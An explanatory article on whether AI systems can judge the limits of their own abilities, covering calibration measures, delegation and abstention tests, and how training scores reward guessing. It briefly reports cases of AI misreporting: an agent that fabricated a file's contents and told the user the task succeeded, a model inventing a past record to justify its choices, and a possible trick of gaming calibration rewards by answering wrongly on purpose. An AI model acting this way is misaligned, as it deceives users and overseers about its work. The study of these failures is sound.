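# Whether an AI system can know the limits of its abilities where feedback never corrected them

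## Capability edges, feedback and the measures of self-assessment

Self-assessment is an AI system's estimate of whether it can do a task. Research on it mostly concerns language models, which learn from large bodies of text to produce text, and agents, which are language models with tools for running code, searching or sending messages. Every such system does some tasks well and fails at others. Training corrects only some of the failures, which raises the question of whether the system can judge its abilities accurately on tasks where it never received corrective feedback.

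Suppose someone asks an agent to move a small firm's payroll records into a new database. The agent can attempt the move, decline it, or hand it to a human engineer. Declining wastes time if the agent would have succeeded, and attempting does damage if it scrambles the records. The right choice depends on the probability of success, which the agent has to estimate before it starts.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of contracts, each for one small Python programming task. A model earned $1 if it accepted and its code worked, lost $1 if it accepted and its code failed, and earned nothing if it declined. If p is the probability of success, accepting is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so a model should accept whenever p is above one half. The experimenters chose the tasks so that a model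 had an even chance of being able to solve each one. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as declining every contract, while a model that judged its own ability perfectly would average 50 cents a contract. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, chose roughly sensibly given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high, so they accepted contracts they should have declined.

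To decide whether to delegate a task, an agent must estimate both its own ability to do it and another agent's. *CADMAS-CTX* (2026), a method for sharing work among agents, records each agent's past outcomes on each kind of subtask and lowers an agent's score when that record is short. An agent passes a subtask on only when a peer's adjusted score beats its own by a set margin. Agents in the benchmark *DecisionBench* (2026) rely more on their own judgement. They are prompted to delegate when a subtask needs a capability "that your own training does not cover", which they can do only if they have some way of telling what their training covered.

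### The edge and the map

The capability edge is the boundary between the tasks a system can do reliably and those it cannot. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, supply a quantity that makes this more exact. A language model usually has some randomness in its output, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong answer on the next. The model's expected accuracy on a question x is

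μ(x) = the probability that a response sampled from the model for x is correct.

The edge is where μ drops below the level that counts as reliable. That level might be 0.99 for payroll and 0.3 for a list of ideas that somebody will sift by hand, so the same model has different edges for different purposes. A single failure says little about where the edge lies. When Yang and colleagues examined questions that a model had got wrong on one try, the expected accuracies covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

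An agent can fail at a task for reasons unrelated to its ability. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) distinguishes whether a task is feasible, which depends on the task and its environment, from whether an agent succeeds at it. For example, an agent without the password to the payroll system cannot do a job that requires it, however skilled the agent is. If it stops for that reason, it has judged its environment correctly, but that does not show whether it understands its own skill.

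A system's capability map is everything it reports, or acts on, about which tasks it would succeed at. This includes stated probabilities, refusals, delegations and requests for help. The system "knows" its edge to the extent that the map matches the edge, which implies nothing about inner awareness. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives limited behavioural evidence of such a map. Across half a million sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic reads this as a sign of some calibration, but warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments and that product features may drive the pattern. The reasons for the stops are another cause for caution. By Claude's own classification, 35% of the stops gave the user a choice between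 approaches, 12% asked for missing credentials or access, and none of the five most common reasons was that the work lay beyond the model's ability.

### Two kinds of feedback

A learner gets task feedback on whether its attempt at a task succeeded, and report feedback on whether its stated chance of success was right. Trainers can supply a lot of task feedback without any report feedback. For example, a model can spend months on programming problems, with a test suite checking every program, while nothing checks what it says about its ability to program.

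Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model under each of two reward schemes. In the usual scheme, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, whatever confidence the model states. In their scheme, the model must also state a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward subtracts (q − 1)² from the score if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. A wrong answer therefore scores −1 if given with full confidence and 0 if given with zero confidence.

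| | Report feedback | No report feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Task feedback | A model earns a reward for a right answer and loses some of it for misjudged confidence, as in the scheme of Damani and colleagues | A programming model earns a reward when its code passes the tests, and nothing scores its predictions |
| No task feedback | A model's reward depends only on how well its stated confidence fits the outcome; a right answer earns nothing in itself | A user asks for help with private software unlike anything in training, and the result never reaches the developers |

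Damani and colleagues cite two earlier methods that rewarded models only for calibration. They warn that a large model could earn the full reward under such methods by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it.

Both kinds of feedback require a person or program to determine whether the attempt succeeded. Report feedback also requires a stated prediction. Where outcomes can't be checked, neither kind is available, and careful wording of the model's reports can't replace the missing feedback.

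### How a region stays uncorrected

In this section, a "region" is a kind of task. Training can score how well a system performs in a region without scoring the system's report of its own ability there, so the word "scored" needs a qualifier whenever the difference matters. Feedback can fail to correct a region in several ways.

Training may not cover some kinds of tasks at all. For example, if a payroll database runs on software released after training ended, an agent had no chance during training to fail at using it.

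Training may also cover the region without scoring the model's work there. For example, a model may have read thousands of discussions of tax law and drafted advice in conversations that nobody followed up. A model trained only on whether its answers were correct is normally in this position with respect to report feedback.

A grader may also score the attempt but miss the error. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested agents on 200 simple reading, writing and searching tasks in environments sabotaged with broken tools or incomplete inputs. In one example, an agent that could not download a file made up the contents, saved them locally and told the user that the task had succeeded. A grader that checked only whether a file was present would pass that run. This would be worse than no feedback, because training would reward the fabrication. It would also distort report feedback. If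 the same grader's verdicts were used to score the model's confidence, an agent that fabricated a file and claimed certainty would get full marks for both the task and its confidence. Its confidence would then predict the grader's verdict, which in such cases differs from actual success.

### What each stage of training corrects

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. Training corrects every prediction based on how the text continued, but the text itself may be mistaken. Pretraining does not involve giving the model a job and checking the result.

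Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of good responses written by people or other models. The model learns to imitate these examples without attempting the tasks itself.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a program, person or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This gives the model task feedback in the full sense, but it provides report feedback only if the designers also score the model's statements about itself. The standard reward for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, checks only the final answer, which also encourages guessing.

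### Measuring a self-assessment

Advance confidence is the probability of success a system states before attempting a task, and after-the-fact confidence is the probability it states after producing an answer. The payroll agent needs advance confidence to decide whether to start and after-the-fact confidence to decide whether to let the new database go live.

Yang and colleagues show that the ideal confidence estimate differs before and after an attempt. Beforehand, it is the expected accuracy μ, so a model that solves a problem six times in ten should state 0.6. Afterwards, the answer it gave is either right or wrong, so a perfect judge would state 1 or 0. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for estimates before, during and after their work. The estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better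 than the usual review afterwards, though the differences were not always significant. One would expect the opposite, since the system has more information after the attempt.

Different measures capture different qualities of an agent's estimates of its own success, so they can disagree sharply. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks and succeed at the same eight. Agent A puts its chance of success at 0.8 before every task. Agent B puts it at 0.9 before each of the eight tasks it completes and at 0.7 before each of the two it fails.

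An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match its success rates, so it should succeed at 80% of the tasks to which it assigns a probability of 0.8. Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but Agent B is not, because it always succeeds at the tasks it rates 0.9 and never at those it rates 0.7.

Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the actual success rate. For Agent A it is zero. Agent B's average stated probability is (8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.7) / 10 = 0.86 and its success rate is 0.8, so it is overconfident by 0.06. This figure understates its errors because Agent B is 0.1 too low on eight tasks and 0.7 too high on two, and the errors mostly cancel. Expected calibration error prevents this by averaging the absolute gap at each level of confidence, weighted by the share of tasks at that level. For Agent B it is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22.

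Discrimination is how well confidence ranks successes above failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. In the example, Agent B orders all sixteen such pairs correctly and scores 1. Agent A ties on all of them and scores 0.5, the same as chance.

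The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Agent A gets (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16, and Agent B gets (8 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.106.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.8 on all ten | 0.9 on the successes, 0.7 on the failures |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.06 |
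| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.22 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.106 |

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe the general trap into which Agent A falls: a forecaster that always states the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated and gives no hint of which attempts will succeed. They also cite a decomposition, due to Murphy in 1973, that explains the two Brier scores. With p the overall success rate,

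Brier score = reliability − resolution + p(1 − p).

Reliability measures the squared error in the stated confidence, and resolution measures how far the success rates at different confidence levels spread around the average. The sum is 0 − 0 + 0.16 for Agent A and 0.106 − 0.16 + 0.16 for Agent B. Agent B's ranking removes all the uncertainty left by the success rate, so its remaining score of 0.106 comes entirely from badly chosen confidence numbers.

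The value of that ranking depends on the stakes. If a contract pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure, both agents accept all ten tasks and make $6 each, since even the lowest estimate, 0.7, is above one half. If failure costs $3 instead, accepting is profitable on average only when p exceeds 0.75. Agent A knows only its average success rate, so it still accepts everything and ends with $2. Agent B can tell which tasks it is more likely to fail, so it refuses the two it would have failed and ends with $8.

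Agent B's numbers are also easy to correct, since relabelling 0.9 as 1 and 0.7 as 0 makes them perfect. As *Last Step Matters* (2026) points out, relabelling that preserves the order of the confidences leaves AUROC unchanged, so this correction does not reduce discrimination. No relabelling can show which tasks Agent A will fail. But choosing Agent B's new labels requires a record of outcomes, which an unscored region lacks. Agent A depends on such a record even more heavily. If it still reports 0.8 in a region where it succeeds 30% of the time, it is overconfident by 0.5.

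Agents often overestimate their chances of success by a wide margin. Kaddour and colleagues report agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. In *Last Step Matters*, agents halfway through long tasks estimated their chance of success at 77% on average and succeeded in 31% of cases. Their expected calibration error, 0.463, equals the difference between the two averages, which is possible only if the calibration errors are all in the same direction, in this case overconfidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence in all three methods it compared, and concluded that the confidence scores were useful for ranking but unusable as probabilities without recalibration.

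The measures also help show what report feedback changes. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores. In a check before training, with the randomness in its output switched off, the agent stated exactly 0.50 at the first step of all 64 tasks. Like Agent A, it gave the same number every time, but its number was less accurate. Training that rewarded success at the game, but not accurate confidence, barely changed the expected calibration error, which was about 0.42 before and 0.43 after. Four rewards that also scored the stated confidence reduced the error to between 0.05 and 0.12, while success at the game stayed at about one in five throughout. Hathidara attributes much of this improvement to the agent learning its base rate, and so becoming a better version of Agent A. Ranking improved less,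 with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

In a starker experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages, and rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, while AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50. The trained model's Brier score was 0.37, equal to its failure rate, as it would be if the model claimed certainty on every question. On six other question sets, where its accuracy was 53.9%, its Brier score was 0.46, again equal to its failure rate. The version whose reward included the stated confidence reached nearly the same accuracy on HotpotQA, 62.1%, with an AUROC of 0.69.

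## How self-assessment is tested

Measuring self-assessment requires knowing how confident the model was and whether its attempt succeeded. Researchers can measure confidence by asking the model for a number, by watching which tasks it chooses to attempt, or by asking it to state its own limits and checking whether they are consistent with one another. They can also deduct points for confident errors. A model can do well on any of these tests for reasons other than self-knowledge.

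### Stated probabilities

In the simplest test, researchers ask a model how likely it is to succeed at a task, let it attempt the task and grade the result. The test is easy to run, works on any system that can write a number and yields measures such as calibration error and AUROC.

A model's stated chance of success may not reflect knowledge of its own abilities. Language models are trained on a great deal of text in which people sound doubtful about obscure questions and confident about familiar ones. Suppose someone asks a model for the running time of a little-known song, and it states a 20% chance of success. It may have detected that it has no information about the song, or it may simply have recognised the kind of question that people find hard. If the model also tends to miss such questions, its estimates would be well calibrated under either explanation. A test can distinguish the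 two only by using questions that look hard but that the model can answer, or that look easy but that it can't.

A stated probability also needs a definite target. The last section distinguished the correctness of one response from the model's expected accuracy on a question, which grading a single response measures only roughly. Suppose a model answers question X correctly nine times in ten and question Y three times in ten. One forecaster states exactly those rates, 0.9 and 0.3, while another states 0.6 for both questions. Their average squared errors depend on what the tester compares the forecasts with:

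| | States 0.9 and 0.3 | States 0.6 for both |
|---|---|---|
| Error against one graded response per question, averaged over luck | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Error against expected accuracy | 0 | 0.09 |

The first forecaster is perfect, but it still has an error of 0.15 when the tester grades single responses. Yang and colleagues prove that the gap between the two rows always equals the average variance of the outcomes. For a question with expected accuracy μ, that variance is μ(1 − μ), which is 0.09 for X and 0.21 for Y, or 0.15 on average. This part of the error comes from randomness in the model's output, so improving the model's advance confidence cannot remove it.

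A single graded response is also a poor measure of ability. If the model fails its one graded attempt at Y, the tester might put its ability at zero and predict that four more attempts would also fail, when the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76. Yang and colleagues measured this error for the model Qwen3-8B on a set of mathematics problems. When they used the grade of one response to forecast whether the model would succeed within a given number of attempts, the mean squared error rose from 0.054 for one attempt to 0.154 for 64. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to predict expected accuracy. Its error fell from 0.047 to 0.013 over the same range. Since the capability edge concerns expected accuracy, a good test of whether a model knows its edge should grade several attempts at each task.

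### Choices in place of statements

Psychologists who study animals can't ask a monkey how sure it is, so they let it skip trials and see whether it skips the ones it would have failed. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this idea to 17 language models released between early 2024 and August 2025. Ackerman never asks the models to state their confidence in these games, whereas Barkan and colleagues, in their contract experiment, asked for probabilities as well as choices.

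Each model first took a baseline test with questions from GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that require reasoning, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ackerman also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA to separate the effect of subject from that of format. Average accuracy ranged from 30% to 75% on multiple choice and from 9% to 42% on short answers, so every model had many successes and failures to tell apart.

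In the Delegate Game, the model is paired with a simulated teammate, and the goal is to maximise the number of questions the team gets right. The model first sees a record of 50 questions, with its own answers, usually ungraded, and whether the teammate got each question right, but not the teammate's answers. It then gets new questions one at a time and either answers or delegates each one. A model that can predict which questions it would miss should delegate those.

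Ackerman tested whether a model chose to answer the questions it had got right at baseline. A model could produce a simple correlation between the two by delegating every question that looks hard, so he used a partial correlation, which measures the association that remains after removing what other variables explain. Those variables included the subject, the difficulty that people assigned to the GPQA questions, the type of answer, the length of the question and its share of non-alphabetic characters. For some models, they also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

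Many models still showed a significant but weak association. The largest partial correlation across all models and question sets was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect, and few models showed the association on all four sets. Newer models generally did better, so these figures may understate what later ones can do.

Ackerman also ran the analysis with a more sensitive measure, the entropy of the model's answer at baseline. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option and high when it spreads it across several. This measure shows whether the model acted on its uncertainty, even if that uncertainty was a poor guide to correctness. The strongest partial correlation with entropy was nearly 0.5.

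The practical benefit was small. A model can match its own accuracy by always answering or its teammate's by always delegating, so good delegation should beat both. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this on any question set, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most teams scored well below what their better partner would have scored alone.

A poor result in the game doesn't prove that a model lacks self-knowledge. Some models rarely delegated even when the teammate's record was perfect, and OpenAI's models were biased towards answering in all but one of the comparisons. Ackerman suspects that training gave them this habit. On questions the models chose to answer, their answers also differed from the baseline nearly 30% of the time, so a single baseline answer is an imperfect record of what a model could do when it made its choice.

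#### How far the game excludes surface difficulty

The statistical controls and the teammate both guard against the model relying on how a question looks. The teammate's record gives the model evidence of difficulty that may differ from what it learned in training, which should discourage it from relying on a general sense of which questions are hard.

To check whether this worked, Ackerman asked the models that return token probabilities to state their confidence in eight bands, from below 5% to above 90%. The stated confidence followed the surface cues more closely than the game decisions did, and in most cases followed baseline entropy less closely. Decisions in a simpler game without a teammate, where the model could pass or risk a point, also depended more on the model's estimate of how hard the question would be for people.

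The game reduces reliance on surface difficulty but does not eliminate it. Surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numeric answers, although they had done better than average on those at baseline. Models may also respond to cues that nobody measured.

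Another worry was that when a model can either answer or delegate in its next token, a strong candidate answer might make the delegation token less likely without any self-assessment. Ackerman ran a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer and then saw the question again. The effect was smaller but generally remained in the models tested.

The explanations that some models volunteered show why it helps to look at their choices. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes invented a graded record. In one explanation it justified delegating by saying it had answered 11 of the 50 earlier questions correctly, and in others it justified keeping the question by saying it had answered 32 correctly. Any one of these explanations would have seemed reasonable on its own.

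#### Predicting an answer without judging it

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate what it would say. The model sees a question it answered in the baseline test and is told, truthfully or not, that its answer was wrong. It must then choose a different answer without seeing the earlier one, so it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed. Ackerman measured this by telling the model, in neutral wording, that its response had been lost and asking it to choose again. If a model changes its answer 20% of the time under the neutral wording and 50% of the time in the game, its score is the increase divided by the largest possible increase, (50 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 37.5%.

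A model could raise this score without anticipating its answer, by picking at random, choosing an implausible option or adding noise to its decision. Random picking would show up as chance accuracy on questions the model had missed at baseline, choosing implausible options as rare switches to the option it had ranked second, and noise as probabilities spread more widely than at baseline. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini raised their scores on both question sets in a way that none of these strategies could explain. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

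The pattern of success across models differed from that in the Delegate Game, which suggests that the two games measure separate skills. A model can predict that it would answer "1911" without being able to tell whether 1911 is right. The Delegate Game is more relevant to finding the limits of a model's abilities.

### Limits that the model draws for itself

Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Line of Duty*, criticised earlier tests for relying on human ideas of what a model can and cannot do. They instead let models set their own feasibility boundaries between tasks they classed as possible and impossible for themselves, then analysed how consistent those boundaries were.

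Kale and Nadadur found that even leading models such as Mistral Large and GPT-4o were "not sure of their own capabilities more than 80% of the time". This could mean that the models were unsure in over 80% of cases, or that they were sure in no more than 80%. The models were also overconfident in some categories of task and too cautious in others, and their self-assessment was weakest on tasks involving time and context.

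*Mirage of Mastery* (2025) tests whether a model's self-assessment stays consistent when a task changes slightly. A model that has memorised the solution to a problem may judge that it can solve problems of that type, then reverse that judgement when the problem changes. Feasibility judgements in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were inconsistent over 45% of the time under logically coherent changes to the tasks.

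Consistency tests can find mistakes without an answer key. Suppose two versions of a task are equally feasible for a model, and the model says it can do one but not the other. One of the verdicts must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. If the model contradicts itself on 40% of such pairs, at least 20% of its verdicts are wrong. This calculation depends on the versions being equally feasible. A small change can make a task so much harder that the model is right to change its verdict.

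A consistency test can't show that a model's self-assessment is right, because a model that claims it can do everything will never contradict itself. This matters for *KnowRL* (2025), in which a model proposes tasks that it believes are feasible or infeasible, guided by a few verified examples, and is rewarded when its judgements agree. Such training can make the model's stated limits more stable, but apart from the verified examples, nothing in the reward ties those limits to what the model can do.

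Some tests don't rely on the model's own account of what it knows. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, used a second model to generate questions and search for places where the entropy of the target model's responses changed sharply. They first checked entropy against human-made sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. On one set, a method based on verbal confidence identified 15.9% of the unanswerable questions, while entropy identified 78.2%. Entropy did worse on the answerable questions, scoring 61.4% against 95.5%. It also misses errors that a model makes consistently, because those answers have low entropy.

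### Scores that charge for confident errors

A test that scores only accuracy doesn't reward a model for admitting ignorance, because only an answer can earn a point. Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a benchmark of difficult medical images from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, began as a test of this kind. The lab's paper *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that expert radiologists correctly diagnosed 83% of the first version's 50 cases, trainees 45% and Gemini 3.0 Pro 51%. These figures don't measure how well a model can tell which of its diagnoses to trust.

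RadLE 2.0 adds a penalty for misplaced confidence. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the new version has 200 cases, and a model either rates its confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 or answers "I don't know". A correct diagnosis with high confidence earns full points, an incorrect one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Human experts scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best of the 16 models scored 758.

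Taking confidence into account changed the models' ranking. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model, close to that of the experts, but Claude Fable 5 led on the main score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand to a human. According to the research team, several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often, The Decoder reports. Open-weight models and models built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often confidently wrong.

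The main score combines diagnostic skill with self-knowledge, so the 230-point gap between the experts and the best model could come from either. The score may also do little to reward intermediate confidence. If lower confidence shrinks the gain and the loss by the same proportion, a model that stakes c points on a diagnosis with probability p of being right can expect cp − c(1 − p) = c(2p − 1) points. Whenever p is above one half, staking the maximum gives the highest expected score, so a model that is 60% sure should claim full confidence. Under the squared penalty of Damani and colleagues, that model does better to state 0.6, which loses 0.24 on average, than to claim certainty, which loses 0.4.

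Rescoring the same answers under different policies can separate the value of knowing when not to answer from the value of skill. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) does this with the Spanish examination for medical residents, in which a wrong answer loses a third of the points a right one earns, so answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above one quarter. The study compares three policies: submitting every answer, submitting only the correct ones (an oracle policy), and leaving a question blank when the estimated chance of success is below one quarter (a calibrated policy).

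For example, suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. Answering every question scores 60 − 40/3, or 46.7 points, and the oracle scores 60. If the calibrated policy leaves 20 questions blank, 18 of which the model had wrong, it scores 58 − 22/3, or 50.7. Choosing when to abstain therefore gains 4 of the possible 13.3 points.

The calibrated policy can't use the model's confidence directly. The model divides its probability among four options, so its top choice always gets at least a quarter, and the rule would never leave a question blank. For each examination, the study instead looks up how often the model was right at similar confidence on seven others, so the policy depends on having the answers to those.

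### Whether the model has an advantage over other predictors

A model may predict its own successes accurately without using any information that an outsider lacks. To test for this, a researcher can give a second model the same question and ask whether the first model would get it right. If the second model predicts just as well, the first model's accuracy is no evidence that it is reading its own internal state. Ackerman cites Binder and colleagues (2024) and Song and colleagues (2025) as defining introspection along these lines, by comparing the information available to a model with that available to a third party.

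For a fair comparison, the second model should be about as capable as the first and have the same information, including any record of the first model's past results. Otherwise, the first model might do better only because the second is worse at prediction, or do worse because the second had more information.

A simpler control replaces the question "Would you get this right?" with "Would a typical AI model get this right?" Suppose the answers to the personal question predict the model's success with an AUROC of 0.75, the answers to the generic question 0.72, and another model's predictions 0.74. The model can then predict to some extent which tasks it will fail, but almost all of that ability comes from information about tasks or about AI in general. It might have learned this from text, a possibility relevant to *Strangers to Themselves*, which is discussed under self-descriptions learned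 from text about AI. Ackerman's question about college-educated people is a similar control, though it concerns how difficult tasks are for humans.

Someone deciding whether to let an agent move the payroll records may not care where its estimate comes from, as long as the estimate is right. The source matters more when the kind of task is unfamiliar. General knowledge about AI may be out of date or describe different models, and a record of past results may contain nothing similar. A signal from the model's own processing of the task would still be available, though it too might be misleading.

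### Testing where feedback never reached

Apart from consistency checks, all these tests require the tester to know whether the model succeeded. This makes uncorrected regions difficult to study, because if a tester has the answers to a set of tasks, a developer could have used them to give the model task feedback, report feedback or both. Self-knowledge is therefore easiest to test in the regions where training could most easily have corrected it.

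Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately withholding feedback. For example, a developer with graded questions in twenty subjects could train a model to state accurate confidence in fifteen of them, give it no feedback on its stated confidence in the other five, and then use the answer keys for those five to test it. Yax and colleagues ran a withheld-topic experiment, described in the section on training a model to predict its own success.

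The result is informative only when compared with the model before this training and with a copy that received feedback on all twenty subjects. Suppose the calibration error on the five withheld subjects is 0.40 before training, 0.15 after feedback on the other fifteen subjects, and 0.10 for the copy with full feedback. Partial feedback then reduced the error by 0.25, which is five sixths of the 0.30 reduction from full feedback.

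Even a result this good could be misleading, because a model with the same success rate in every subject could achieve it by outputting that rate every time, like Agent A in the last section. The researchers should therefore include withheld subjects where the model's success rate is much higher or lower, and report AUROC alongside calibration.

Experimenters also need to specify which feedback they withheld. A model that received no report feedback on chemistry may still have received task feedback on it. An experimenter who starts from a commercial model may not know what its developer trained it on. Ackerman acknowledges that some models may have learned in training which types of question they are bad at, although he considers this unlikely for the obscure factual questions in his tests.

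The greatest limitation is that the topics withheld from training can still be graded. Their questions tend to be short, with definite answers, and are often in the same format as the training questions. A model that learns to lower its confidence on longer medical questions can apply the same rule to longer legal questions. That rule may be useless for drafting a merger strategy or judging whether a research programme is worth pursuing.

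Tasks that nobody can grade also differ systematically from other tasks. People may be unable to grade work because it is very long, experts disagree about it, or its errors are hard to notice. These same features could make a model more likely to fail and less likely to detect its failure. If so, results from withheld topics would overstate the model's self-knowledge on ungraded work.

Developers can narrow this gap by paying for grading that would be too expensive to use in training. A panel of tax lawyers might spend a week checking fifty pieces of advice, which is too few to train a model but enough to reveal severe overconfidence. Where even a panel can't decide which answer is right, testers can look for contradictions in the model's verdicts. These set a minimum for its error rate but can't show how much higher the true rate is.

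## Which errors training leaves without a cost

Training does not penalize a model for misjudging its own ability when no score used in training depends on that judgement. This happens in subjects that no grader covers, and also in graded subjects, because graders usually give a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance the same score.

### The incentive to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who bluff in exams. Models keep producing hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence, and the paper attributes much of this to how models are scored.

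Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Even a model with no information about a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of naming the date, so it would score higher on average by guessing.

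The rule also makes self-knowledge useless for deciding whether to answer. The best action is the same whether p is 0.9 or 0.003, so a model that can tell these cases apart scores no better than one that can't.

Charging for wrong answers changes this. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1, and let each wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. Answering is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points on average. This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the expected score is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3. A model with a 90% chance of being right gains 0.6 points on average by answering, and a model with a 60% chance loses 0.6. The threshold is the same as for the contracts in the first section that paid $1 for success and cost $3 for failure. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 beside this threshold, which is a slip, since 2 corresponds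 to t = 2/3.)

Most influential tests score a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of their work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that benchmark scores influence models indirectly, through developers who choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by their effect on the scores. The standard reward for reasoning models applies the same scoring rule directly in training.

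Kalai and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's small models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Ackerman also used. The results show what scoring by accuracy fails to reward. The last two rows of the table can be derived from the first three.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
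| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told the models that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. It answered about 62 more questions in every hundred and got about 6 more right, or roughly one in ten of the additional answers. It had been right on 43% of the questions it originally chose to answer. It had therefore abstained on questions it was less likely to get right, whether because it recognised its own ignorance or just the kind of question that people find obscure.

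### Which skills the checks reach

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and trainers can get millions of scores cheaply only where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run a test suite on a piece of code, but it can't determine whether a eulogy was fitting or whether a company was right to settle a lawsuit. Trainers can ask people or other models to grade such work, but people are slow and models make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues point out that models used as graders have sometimes marked long, incorrect answers as correct, even in mathematics.

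Training therefore scores some skills heavily and others hardly at all. This would make a system's abilities uneven, or "jagged", to the extent that getting better at the heavily scored skills doesn't improve the rest.

In the HotpotQA experiment of Damani and colleagues, described in the first section, rewarding only correct answers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HotpotQA by 23.3 percentage points. Its average accuracy on the six other question sets, which covered trivia, science, mathematics and common sense, rose only from 53.3% to 53.9%. Training on mathematics likewise improved accuracy in other subjects only marginally. One variant, which first imitated 500 worked examples and then trained with a reward that included its stated confidence, lost a good deal of accuracy outside mathematics, possibly because the imitation stage overwrote earlier learning.

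This experiment is limited evidence about commercial systems, because their developers train much larger models on a far broader mixture of tasks, and that breadth may spread gains further. But it shows that a large gain in a scored area can leave ability elsewhere almost unchanged.

A model's abilities can be uneven because of how it processes text, as well as how it is scored. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word has one. Language models process text as tokens, here probably D, EEP, SEE and K, so they don't have direct access to the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out and counts reliably. A person who can summarise a physics paper can also count letters, so human experience is a poor guide to where models have such gaps.

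Training can also give little feedback on some questions in a subject where a program checks the answers. Damani and colleagues used a training method called GRPO, in which the model attempts each question several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and there is nothing to reinforce. Questions far beyond the model's ability therefore have little effect on it, whether it answered them with certainty or said it didn't know.

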